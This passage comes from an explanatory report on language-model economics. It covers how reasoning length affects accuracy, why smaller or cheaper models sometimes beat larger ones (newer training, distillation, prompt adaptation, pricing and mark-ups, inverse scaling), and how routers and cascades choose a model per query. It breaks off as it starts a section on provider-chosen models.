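| Predicting students' grades without examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini | Qwen3-32B improved |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4, o3 and R1, when they chose how long to reason | Mixed results when the researchers set the budget |

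The failures had different causes. On the counting questions, Opus 4 kept returning to the irrelevant details. When predicting grades, it gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving the models a few worked examples largely fixed this. In the longest attempts at the logic puzzles, the models often tested too many possibilities and doubted correct deductions. Longer reasoning does not always hurt, since the models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned.

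Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They requested different amounts of reasoning, and they also ran each question five times and sorted the answers by length. Sorting showed the largest drop: with five irrelevant maths statements, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. But R1 showed no such drop when the researchers requested longer reasoning. Its reasoning may have run longer on attempts that had already gone wrong, in which case a shorter limit wouldn't have helped. The evidence that longer reasoning hurts accuracy is stronger for Opus 4, whose accuracy fell under both methods.

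The same caution applies to other studies that sort answers by length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% of maths problems right at its best length but 44.4% in the longest tenth of its answers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% right in its longest tenth. Harder problems take longer and produce more errors, so some of R1's decline would occur even if extra reasoning did no harm.

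*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) shows more directly that models often reach the right answer and then reason their way to a wrong one. Stopping each attempt at its first correct answer would therefore raise accuracy, but that requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) assigned the length of reasoning at random, so the tendency of confused attempts to run long did not distort the comparison. Telling models to reason longer lowered accuracy by 17.3 points on questions with genuinely uncertain answers, but did not lower it on similar questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in three Qwen models, inconclusive in the two frontier models and reversed in one small model.

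*Lost in the Noise* (January 2026), a follow-up, sorted answers by length as Gema and colleagues did. When distracting material was present, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested. Without it, they were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. The study extends the original finding to more realistic tasks, including customer service, but has the same weakness as other comparisons by length.

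No one seems to have published a rerun of the original tasks on the current leading models, so it is unclear whether those models still fail in the same way. On other tasks, some recent models score lower at higher effort settings. In *Argo-Bench*, Qwen 3.8 Max fell from 26.3 at medium effort to 24.4 at high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 26.9 to 26.2. Qwen's score may have dropped because it can hold less text at once than the other models. All 65 runs that ran out of space were Qwen's. Longer reasoning fills that space sooner, so a model can fail at high effort even if its reasoning is sound.

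## Why a cheaper or smaller model can beat a more expensive one

Larger models usually do better than smaller ones trained the same way. But buyers choose among models that different companies trained in different years for different purposes, and each company sets its own prices. Any of these differences can outweigh size. On a few tasks, larger models have also done worse because of their size.

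### Newer training

Better data, longer training and better algorithms raise the quality that a developer can get from a given number of parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this as *capability density*:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. Density is this count divided by the model's actual parameter count, so a model with 7 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 21 billion has a density of 3.

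In a fit to 29 open models, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). That is roughly twelvefold a year. If the trend holds, a model k times smaller than an older one should match it if it is newer by

3.3 × log₂(k) months

For a model a tenth of the size, that is 11 months. The trend describes the best models at each date, not typical ones. It also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since nobody can yet measure a model's capability in absolute terms.

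Factual knowledge depends more on a model's size than on its release date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in size raised accuracy on factual questions by about 15 percentage points. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the densing law predicts 1.29. A small new model can therefore beat a large old one at maths and still know fewer facts.

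The price of a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives an extreme case. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does better on most benchmarks, cost $0.10 in February 2025.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the trend across many models, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark, so long reasoning counts towards the cost. They then estimated how fast the cost of a fixed score fell among models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score:

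- On GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5).
- On a mock version of AIME, it fell by a factor of 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9).
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the estimate is 4.7, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which carry smaller mark-ups. They also allowed for hardware costs, which fall by about 30% a year. Their estimates imply this breakdown:

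| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Faster fall among all models than among open ones | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

They attribute the third row to competition. "Algorithms" is a broad category here that includes better training data and distillation.

These figures describe the best-value models at each date, but a newer model is not always better value. Across all the open models in the data, the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is less than cheaper hardware alone would produce.

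The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top score band and 1.7 in the bottom band. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Always using the best model therefore gets more expensive each year, even though matching last year's best score gets much cheaper.

Part of the improvement in scores comes from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose 3.7-fold a year among the best-value models, but only about twofold at a fixed cost. At the fixed-cost rate, a buyer whose model answered half the questions correctly could expect to get 66% correct a year later for the same money.

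More recent estimates of the fall in price are higher. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, finds that prices have fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) estimates a fall of about 30-fold over the previous year, based on Artificial Analysis' task costs. The studies cover different periods and tests, and the rate depends heavily on the level of performance. A model that costs a tenth as much catches up in 17 months if prices fall 5.3-fold a year, in 11 months at 13-fold, and in 8 months at 30-fold.

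Small models may benefit less than large ones from new methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that training became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale account for all but a factor of 2.6 of that gain. Most of that period predates the models in the densing-law and price studies, so the estimate may not describe recent progress.

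### Distillation and specialisation

A general model has to handle every subject, but many buyers need a model for only one narrow job. Developers can train a small model for that job, either on examples that people have labelled or on the outputs of a larger model (*distillation*).

Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe a small model that checks content on Airbnb for violations of its policy on prices and payments. The model has 2 billion effective parameters (here its nominal size, not the densing-law measure). On 10,000 examples that were not in its training data, it matched the quality of frontier models at about 1% of the cost. It also answered in under a tenth of a second. Airbnb needs a score within a fifth of a second, which rules out any model that takes longer, however accurate.

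Specialised training can also teach a model something that general training leaves out. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a model that picks out financial documents relevant to investment decisions. Investors find this judgment hard to put into words, so a general model is unlikely to have learned it from public text. The team trained the model on experts' labels and used a form of distillation in which the smaller model writes answers and stronger models correct them. The resulting model beat frontier models at a fraction of their cost.

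A distilled model can beat the model it learned from. In *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, Jesson, Bianconi and colleagues had a large model do a task many times, used software to select the good outputs, and trained a small model on those. They report that small models trained this way can beat the large one at up to 30 times lower cost. Filtering makes this possible. If the large model is right 60% of the time and the filter removes 90% of its mistakes, 94% of the training examples are right. Jesson and colleagues work for TensorZero, which makes software for this purpose, and the 30-fold saving is their best result rather than a typical one.

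Most of these results come from companies' tests of their own products, but one covers seven months of real use. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini trained a 12-billion-parameter model to answer banking questions, using only 143 million tokens of data. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment*, the share of customer queries it resolved was 7.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's in a sample of 3,297 interactions at a large American financial institution. If half the interactions went to each model, the margin of error would be at most 3.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer general model might have done better.

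The gains from training a small model often shrink outside the training domain. Toloka's *Teaching a 4B agent enterprise tool use* reports that training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate from about 6% to 71% across 11 simulated business systems. On the one system of the 11 that it had not seen in training, for airline cargo, it reached only 43.5%. On τ³-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, its score rose from 56.6 to 59.4.

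Specialised training has a fixed cost, so it pays off only with enough queries:

break-even queries = fixed cost / (cost per query of the large model − cost per query of the small one)

In Snorkel AI's *How tool discipline let a 4B model outsmart a 235B giant*, each training run cost under $500. If the large model costs 2 cents per query and the small one 0.2 cents, a $500 run pays for itself after about 28,000 queries. If staff also spend $50,000 worth of time preparing data and maintaining the model, breaking even takes about 2.8 million queries.

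### Instructions written for the model

A prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another. Not Diamond's *Better Models, Worse Results* (2025) describes customers who switched to a newer model, kept their old prompts and got worse results. Not Diamond sells a service that rewrites prompts, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, a test that gives every model the same prompt partly measures how well the prompt suits each model, and a cheaper model can score higher for that reason alone.

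*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, December 2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark that adapted the instructions to each model's typical failures. The experiment measured success on held-out tasks, which were not used to write the instructions, and the full inference cost under three budgets. In one configuration, the system also passed difficult situations to a larger model, which is called *escalation*. Any benefit from escalation is not due to better instructions.

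If the small model escalated to the frontier model itself, the 7% figure means the frontier model did at most 7% of the work, measured by its usual cost per task. That share could still improve results a lot if most failures come from a few difficult steps. To separate the effect of escalation from that of adapted instructions, a tester needs to run the small model with ordinary and with adapted instructions, each with and without escalation.

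Other work has tested each method separately. In Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, which used no escalation, rewriting the instructions for GPT-5 mini raised its success rate on telecoms customer-service tasks from 55% to about 67%. But the test had only 20 scenarios, each run twice, so the gain is about five extra successes in 40 runs and could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for escalation is stronger. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) used a small model by default and switched to a stronger one when monitoring software detected signs of trouble, such as repeated actions. Success rates were similar to using the stronger model throughout, and costs fell by up to 74.6%. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues combined escalation with relevant worked examples in the prompt, using agreement between several answers to decide when to escalate.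 This improved the trade-off between cost and accuracy without retraining.

Nambiar's costs exclude the developers' time. Suppose the frontier model costs $1 per conversation and the adapted system 7 cents. If adapting the instructions costs $20,000, it takes about 21,500 conversations to recover that cost, and a new model may need different instructions. The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, and a bank may have to pay staff to check them.

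Matching a frontier model also means little when the frontier model does badly. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that frontier models succeed in about 25% of single attempts on τ-Banking, a test in which the agent has to find the bank's policies itself. Even with the necessary documents in the prompt, the best models reach only about 40%.

Instructions matter more when the budget is tight. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests how well developers, including AI agents, can build customer-service agents under cost limits. Without a limit, giving a frontier model such as Claude Opus 5 the company's policy and tools is enough to make a good agent. The easy budget still covers such a model for every conversation, but the hard budget allows only models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the developer has to shorten prompts and divide the work among models.

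### Mark-ups, tiers and competition

A model's listed price is its serving cost multiplied by a mark-up, and mark-ups vary widely. Suppose a small model costs $0.80 per million tokens to serve and its provider charges five times that, or $4.00. A larger model costs $2.00 to serve, and its provider charges 1.2 times that, or $2.40. The smaller model is more expensive only because its mark-up is higher.

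A cheaper model can beat a more expensive one partly because the expensive model's price is out of date. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model whose price changed during the period they studied, so closed models tend to keep their launch prices while newer ones undercut them. Some old open models became more expensive because the cheapest hosts stopped offering them.

Many companies also sell their models in tiers and charge much more for the flagship than for the next model down. Martindale reported in September 2026 that mid-tier models delivered 90% of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost (*Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*). Whether the last 10% is worth six times the price depends on the task.

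Du studied how prices changed in each tier between 2020 and early 2026. The half-life is the time it takes for the price to halve, and the last column shows how much of the variation in prices the trend explains.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

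Flagship prices show almost no trend, and even in the other tiers the date explains less than a third of the variation in price. Sorting models into tiers partly by price also makes prices look like they fell more slowly than they did. For example, a new flagship-quality model that costs $2 counts as mid-tier, so it doesn't lower the flagship average.

Du attributes the lack of a flagship trend to a premium for reasoning models, and calculates it by dividing the average input price of new reasoning models by that of other new models:

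| Quarter | Reasoning models | Other models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | $15.00 | $0.18 | 83.3 |
| October–December 2024 | $15.00 | $0.80 | 18.8 |
| January–March 2025 | $0.55 | $1.07 | 0.51 |
| April–June 2025 | $10.00 | $0.43 | 23.4 |

The average ratio of 31.5 isn't a reliable estimate of what reasoning adds to the price, because it covers only four quarters, with one reasoning model in each, and the first quarter raises the average. The geometric mean, which suits ratios better, is 11.7. The calculation also compares OpenAI's top reasoning models with much cheaper models that differ in more than reasoning. With current models, much of the extra cost of reasoning comes from the number of tokens rather than their price.

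The third row comes from DeepSeek-R1, which launched at $0.55 when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du argues that o1's high price must have reflected market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning so cheaply if it were inherently expensive. The gap shows that a reasoning model need not cost $15, but we can't infer o1's mark-up from it, because o1 may have been a larger model and DeepSeek may have accepted thin margins to win customers.

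Du also cites GPT-4.5, which cost about 30 times as much as GPT-4o in February 2025, as a sign that frontier prices depend more on perceived capability than on computing costs. But by Du's figures, training GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3, so it was probably a very large model and expensive to serve.

Competition has made it harder for sellers to charge high mark-ups. Du measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares in percent. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is like going from about 2.2 equal-sized companies to 4.8. The shares are estimates because Du had no sales data. Prices show a statistical break in May 2024, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens and DeepSeek offered its V2 model at $0.14.

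Du disagrees with Gundlach and colleagues about hardware. Du finds that hardware contributed almost nothing to the fall in prices, and credits software and model design instead. But Du's method attributes to software and model design any part of the fall that measured costs don't explain, so lower mark-ups would count as technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using open models.

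### When larger models do worse

In 2022, a group of researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They gave awards to 11 tasks, though none was strong enough for the top two prizes. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) described the results in *Inverse Scaling* and suggested four causes:

- The model repeats a memorised text instead of following the instructions. Asked to end a well-known saying with a different word, it gives the usual ending.
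- It imitates a bad pattern in its training data, such as a common error in reasoning.
- It does an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing.
- It draws the wrong lesson from correct examples. In one task, bets that were wise in advance also turned out well in every example, so the model judged the final bet by its result.

The third cause can be expressed as a formula. Take a question with two possible answers and a "not" in it. Let q be the chance that the model would answer correctly without the "not", and n the chance that it notices the "not". Its score is

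n × q + (1 − n) × (1 − q)

When a model is more likely to miss the "not" than to notice it (n below one half), knowing the subject better (a higher q) lowers its score. A small model that only guesses (q = 0.5) scores 50%. A medium model that knows the subject but usually misses the "not" (q = 0.9, n = 0.1) scores 18%. A large model that almost always knows the subject and notices the "not" (q = n = 0.95) scores about 90%.

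Later in 2022, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, by Wei and colleagues, tested the 11 tasks on larger models, including one with 540 billion parameters. Six tasks showed this U-shaped pattern, with scores falling and then recovering as models grew. Scores rose with size on one task and still declined on four. Giving the model a worked example or asking it to reason step by step helped further. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got the task about bets entirely right, although OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they grew. Much of the original evidence therefore describes a decline that reversed in larger models.

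There is some evidence that size can reduce consistency in recent models. Princeton researchers who test the reliability of AI agents report that smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency, although calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with size.

This doesn't mean that the larger models are less accurate. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, two independent runs agree on success or failure with probability

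p² + (1 − p)²

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, two independent attempts will both succeed or both fail 82% of the time when p is 0.1, but 50% of the time when p is 0.5. A model that nearly always fails can therefore look more consistent than one that succeeds half the time, unless the measure of consistency corrects for success rate.

Companies rarely disclose the sizes of their leading models, so it is hard to tell whether larger ones are still less accurate on any task. Showing such inverse scaling would require a current family of models with known sizes and the same training.

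### Which causes reverse the effect of size

Inverse scaling is the only case in which greater size itself makes a model worse, since the larger model does worse even with the same training and instructions. Finding the problem requires testing models on the task itself, because it can't be seen from their price or size.

Newer training, distillation, specialisation and adapted instructions can make a smaller model better than a larger one. A larger model given the same treatment would usually be better still, but it would cost more to serve. On a narrow task, the small model may already be close to the highest possible score, so the larger one would add little.

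Because of mark-ups and old prices, a more expensive model isn't necessarily larger. Neither factor changes a model's answers, so a buyer can sometimes get the same quality for less by choosing another host for the same open model.

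## Choosing a model for each query

Instead of using one model for everything, a buyer can have software choose a model for each query (routing), or try a cheap model first and call an expensive one only if the first answer looks wrong (a cascade). Both can save a lot of money when cheap models handle most queries well, but they have done much less to raise quality above that of the best single model. A buyer who runs the router wants the best answer for the money, but a provider who runs it doesn't always have the same goal.

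### Why the better model sometimes loses

In *LLMRouterBench*, published in January 2026, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 had the highest average score of 13 flagship models. But it solved 15.8% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench, compared with 34.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. On SimpleQA, the open model Qwen3-235B got 53.8% of questions right for a total of $0.20, while GPT-5 got 47.9% right for $57.25.

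Differences like these come mostly from how developers trained the models, but partly from chance. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time may fail on an attempt where a weaker model succeeds. A router chooses a model before any has answered, so it can use consistent differences between models but can't predict these chance results.

The possible gain from choosing a model for each query is large. In an invented example, a model called Ash costs one cent per query and another called Dogwood costs 20 cents. Dogwood alone gets 80 of 100 queries right for $20.00. A perfect router would send Dogwood only the 35 queries that Ash can't answer and Dogwood can, and give Ash the rest. It would get 85 right for $7.65.

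### How a router works

A typical router takes four steps:

1. It turns the query into features. Agrawal and Gupta (2025), in *LLMRank*, use the type of task, its apparent difficulty, the knowledge it needs, the form of the answer and the length of the prompt, along with a numerical summary of the text.
2. It predicts how likely each model is to answer correctly, based on earlier queries with known results. The simplest method finds the most similar earlier queries and counts how often each model got them right.
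3. It predicts what each model will cost.
4. It chooses the model with the highest predicted utility, V × p − c if waiting costs nothing, where V is again the value of a correct answer.

Suppose the router estimates that a small model has a 70% chance of answering a query correctly at a cost of 0.2 cents, and a large model has an 85% chance at 4 cents. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents, the small model is the better choice, with an expected value after cost of 6.8 cents, compared with 4.5 cents for the large one. The large model is the better choice once a correct answer is worth more than about 25 cents.

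Agrawal and Gupta tested their router on older models, of which GPT-4 was the best. GPT-4 alone scored 81.2% for $17.24. The router scored 84.3% for $5.78 when set to maximise quality, and 79.4% for $1.41 at a cheaper setting. These models' prices varied enormously, which made it easy to save money.

With two models, the cost falls by a factor of

r / (s × r + 1 − s)

where r is the ratio of their costs per query and s is the share of queries that go to the expensive one. If the expensive model costs 25 times as much and gets 2% of queries, the total falls about 17-fold. But hard queries are often long. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, calculate that if those 2% use 100 times as many tokens as the others, the bill falls by a factor of only 1.46.

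To save much money, a router has to identify which queries the cheap model will get right, and predictions that are accurate on average may not do that. In another of their examples, the cheap model is right 90% of the time and the expensive one 99%, and the router predicts a 90% chance of success for the cheap model on every query. That prediction is correct on average, but it doesn't distinguish one query from another. To reach 98% accuracy, the router has to send 89% of queries to the expensive model, and the bill falls by only about a tenth.

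An average can hide serious failures too. A cheap model that is right on 99% of queries could be wrong on every question about drug interactions, if those make up the other 1% of queries. Elbakoury and colleagues therefore suggest setting a separate minimum quality for each important group of queries.

### When a cascade saves money

A cascade pays c1 for the cheap model's answer to every query. If it accepts a share a of those answers, it pays c2 for the expensive model on the remaining 1 − a. The average cost per query is

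c1 + (1 − a) × c2

Using the expensive model for everything costs c2, so the cascade saves money when

a > c1/c2

If the cheap model costs 1 cent per query and the expensive one 10 cents, a cascade saves money over always using the expensive model when it accepts more than 10% of the cheap model's answers. That threshold is low, but a cascade can meet it by accepting bad answers.

If checking each answer costs k, a cascade saves money only when it accepts more than (c1 + k)/c2 of the cheaper model's answers, where c1 and c2 are the costs per query of the cheaper and more expensive models. If those costs are 1 cent and 10 cents, a half-cent check raises the threshold from 10% to 15%. With a 9-cent check, the cascade can't save anything even if it accepts every answer.

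Wrongly accepted answers have a cost as well. Let b be the share of queries on which the cascade accepts a wrong answer that the expensive model would have got right. Let g be the share on which it accepts a right answer that the expensive model would have got wrong. The cascade is worthwhile if

a × c2 − c1 − k > V × (b − g)

Suppose the cheap model is right 70% of the time, and a half-cent check accepts all its right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones. Then a is 76%, and the cascade saves 6.1 cents per query. If b is 3% and g is 1%, the cascade produces two fewer correct answers per 100 queries than the expensive model alone, so it is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth less than $3.05.

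A cascade can judge an actual answer, while a router must choose a model from the query alone. But whenever the cascade rejects the first answer, the buyer pays for two answers and waits for both.

The best-known early systems are FrugalGPT, a cascade from 2023, and RouteLLM, a router from 2024. FrugalGPT uses a small model to score each answer and sends the query to the next model if the score is too low. RouteLLM was trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It estimates the chance that the stronger of two models would give the better answer, and uses that model if the chance is high enough. Commercial routers followed, including one from Amazon that cuts costs by about 30% within a family of models, according to *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026).

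### LLMRouterBench

Developers have usually tested their routers on different models and questions, so their results are hard to compare. Li and colleagues tested ten routing methods under the same conditions. They collected about 400,000 answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. They trained the routers on 70% of the questions and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this with five random splits.

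The benchmark has two main reference points. *Best Single* is the one model with the highest average accuracy. The *Oracle* is a selection made in hindsight of the cheapest correct answer from all the models' answers, if there is one.

Li and colleagues compared five routers on accuracy alone, using one pool of 20 small models with about 7 billion parameters each. The best single model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 68.0%. Four of the routers did better, at 70.3% to 71.9%, but the fifth, RouterDC, scored 61.3%. The Oracle scored 91.6%. The routers did worst on questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, where two of the leading routers picked a correct model less than a quarter of the time.

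The other pool has 13 flagship models from 2025 with very different prices. The table gives the average accuracy over ten datasets and the total cost of answering the test questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B for everything | 55.7% | $6.93 |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | $18.65 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59.15 |
| GPT-5 for everything (Best Single) | 66.0% | $125.60 |
| Avengers-Pro, cheaper setting | 66.2% | $87.34 |
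| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111.26 |
| GraphRouter, most accurate setting | 67.8% | $150.32 |
| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.6% | $123.62 |
| Best model for each dataset | 69.2% | $126.26 |
| Oracle | 85.7% | $23.04 |

HybridLLM and FrugalGPT, which both chose between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, cost less than GPT-5 alone but were much less accurate. Sending a random 44% of queries to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B would cost as much as FrugalGPT and score about 60.2%, slightly higher than FrugalGPT's score.

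The commercial router OpenRouter also fell short, although its own, larger pool of models included GPT-5. On the nine datasets for which it has scores, it averaged 49.7% for $82, while GPT-5 averaged 65.6% for $107.

Avengers-Pro did best. It groups similar questions and uses the models that did well on each group. The best of 101 settings matched GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less money, but a buyer who had to choose a setting in advance might save less.

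Some of the other gains look doubtful. At its cheapest setting, GraphRouter almost matched Qwen3-235B in cost on every dataset and in accuracy on nine of the ten, so it probably sent nearly every query to that model. Yet on ArenaHard, a test of following instructions, GraphRouter scored 85.1% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.2%. The routers and the single models may have been scored differently there. Without ArenaHard, the lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.2 for GraphRouter at its most accurate setting, and from 1.7 to 0.7 for RouteLLM. Avengers-Pro still leads by more than two points.

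Most of that lead comes from SWE-Bench, where Avengers-Pro scored 35.2% and GPT-5 scored 16.7%. A buyer could get the same benefit by noticing that another model is better at fixing software and using it for all such work. In both pools, choosing the best model for each dataset beats every router, but this requires knowing which dataset a question comes from and how the models did on it.

### What the Oracle gap measures

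The Oracle, which picks the cheapest model already known to have answered each query correctly, beats GPT-5 by almost 20 points at less than a fifth of the cost. This gap probably overstates how much routers can improve, because some of those correct answers are lucky guesses that a router couldn't predict without knowing the answers.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives a simple example. Ten equally good models each have a 10% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of one another. At least one of them is right with probability

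1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

The Oracle therefore scores 65%. A router has to choose one model before any answer is available, so it scores 10% whichever one it chooses.

Multiple-choice tests make lucky guesses especially likely. If 20 models guess at random among four options, at least one is right 99.7% of the time. In the pool of small models, the Oracle scored 97% on GPQA, a four-option test on which the best model scored 59%. The models weren't all guessing, but an Oracle score that high isn't evidence that they know different things.

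A single answer from each model doesn't show whether the model can reliably solve a question or just got lucky. Suppose two models each get half the questions right, and at least one of them is right on 75%, so the Oracle scores 75%. If each model has a 50% chance of getting any question right, a perfect router would score only 50%. If each model instead reliably solves its own half of the questions, and the two halves partly overlap, a perfect router would score 75%.

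Repeated sampling would show which case it is, because the random models would get different questions right each time. With enough samples, a tester can estimate each model's chance of answering each question correctly. Taking the highest chance on each question and averaging across questions gives the most that any router could score on average, and anything the Oracle scores above that is luck.

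The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a tester should use half of the samples to pick the best model for each question and the other half to score it. Repeating a question can't expose a model that makes the same lucky guess every time, but reordering the answer options can. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), which chooses among ways of running a single model, found that two-thirds of the ways that seemed to succeed on one test failed when the options were reordered.

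Chen applied the first method to 11 open models, using 30 answers per question from each. If the models' answers are independent, luck adds 0.4 points to the Oracle's score on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA Diamond. Both these models and those in LLMRouterBench ran at a low temperature, which makes answers vary less, so this kind of luck probably explains only part of the 20-point gap in LLMRouterBench.

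The gap between the Oracle and the best model also depends on how many tokens the models can write. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared four models on GSM8K. The gap was 16.9 points with a limit of about 256 tokens, but 3.5 points with 4,096. Under the tight limit, the Oracle may mainly have been picking whichever model finished its answer.

### Later results

Research since January has mostly confirmed that routers perform alike and gain little accuracy over the best single model. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five were within 0.22 points of one another on average, and the best was 11 to 29 points below the Oracle. Simply choosing the model that had worked on the most similar earlier queries did about as well as any other method.

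On one of the five benchmarks, several routers that represented the query in different ways scored exactly 80.27%, probably because they all sent every query to the same model. The best method averaged 80.39%, so analyzing the queries gained about a tenth of a point. On another benchmark, using more than ten times as much training data and larger, better-adapted text encoders raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points.

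Lu and colleagues also tested whether luck explained the gap between the best router and the Oracle. They took ten answers from each model to each query and counted the model as correct if most of its answers were. About 93% of the gap remained. This method still somewhat overstates the Oracle's accuracy, because it treats a model that is right 60% of the time on a query as always right. But the result suggests that most of the gap on that benchmark is real, and that routers can't predict from the query alone which model will succeed.

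There may be less to gain among current models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 294 questions in English, Korean and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice in August with identical settings, and 5.4% of the scores changed between runs. Counting only answers that were correct both times, Opus 5 got 245 questions right and the Oracle got 274. Using one fixed model for each of seven task types recovered 21 of the 29 questions separating them. Seven of the other eight were coding problems.

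Lee then made a table that assigns a fixed model to each combination of task type and language:

| Method | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 for everything | 245 | $7.69 |
| Fixed table | 262 | $3.33 |
| Fixed table, with Grok 4.3 for all coding | 259 | $0.51 |

The last two rows differ so much in cost mainly because the first table uses Claude Fable 5 for coding questions in Korean, which accounts for 88% of its cost. For most buyers, three more correct answers would not justify the extra $2.82, and the three-answer difference could be due to chance.

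The accuracy figures in both tables are probably too high, because Lee used the same questions to choose the models and to measure the result. Each combination has only 14 questions. If 14 equally good models each had an independent 80% chance of answering a question correctly, the top scorer on a set of 14 questions would average about 96% on that set but only 80% on new questions. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the error in Lee's figures should be much smaller. The cost savings are more convincing than the gain in accuracy.

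Three other recent papers support the conclusion about accuracy. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that when accuracy was the only goal, none of the routers it tested beat the best single model on queries unlike those in the routers' training data. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) found that routers with common improvements don't reliably beat the best single model across datasets. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) suggests that even a perfect router might gain little from strong reasoning models. One estimate of the possible gain is 1.27 points.

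A buyer with several specialised models has more reason to use a router than one choosing among general flagships. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026), chance could account for much of the gap between models that had received only light extra training, and no router clearly helped. After stronger training on different datasets, the models had different strengths, and routers improved accuracy at some settings.

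Routers can also keep learning while in use. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) reports better trade-offs between accuracy and cost with such a router than with strong fixed routers. The router gets only the chosen model's result for each query, so it has to use some queries to try models that may be worse. The paper's method reduces the need for these trials by estimating how similar models would have done. It still needs feedback on whether each answer was good, which many buyers don't have.

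## When the provider chooses the model

People who use a chatbot free or for a flat monthly fee often leave the choice of model to the provider. The provider pays to serve each answer, while the user only has to wait for it, so they can prefer different models even when they agree on which is more accurate. Mahmood analyses this conflict as a game between one provider and one subscriber.

### The routing game

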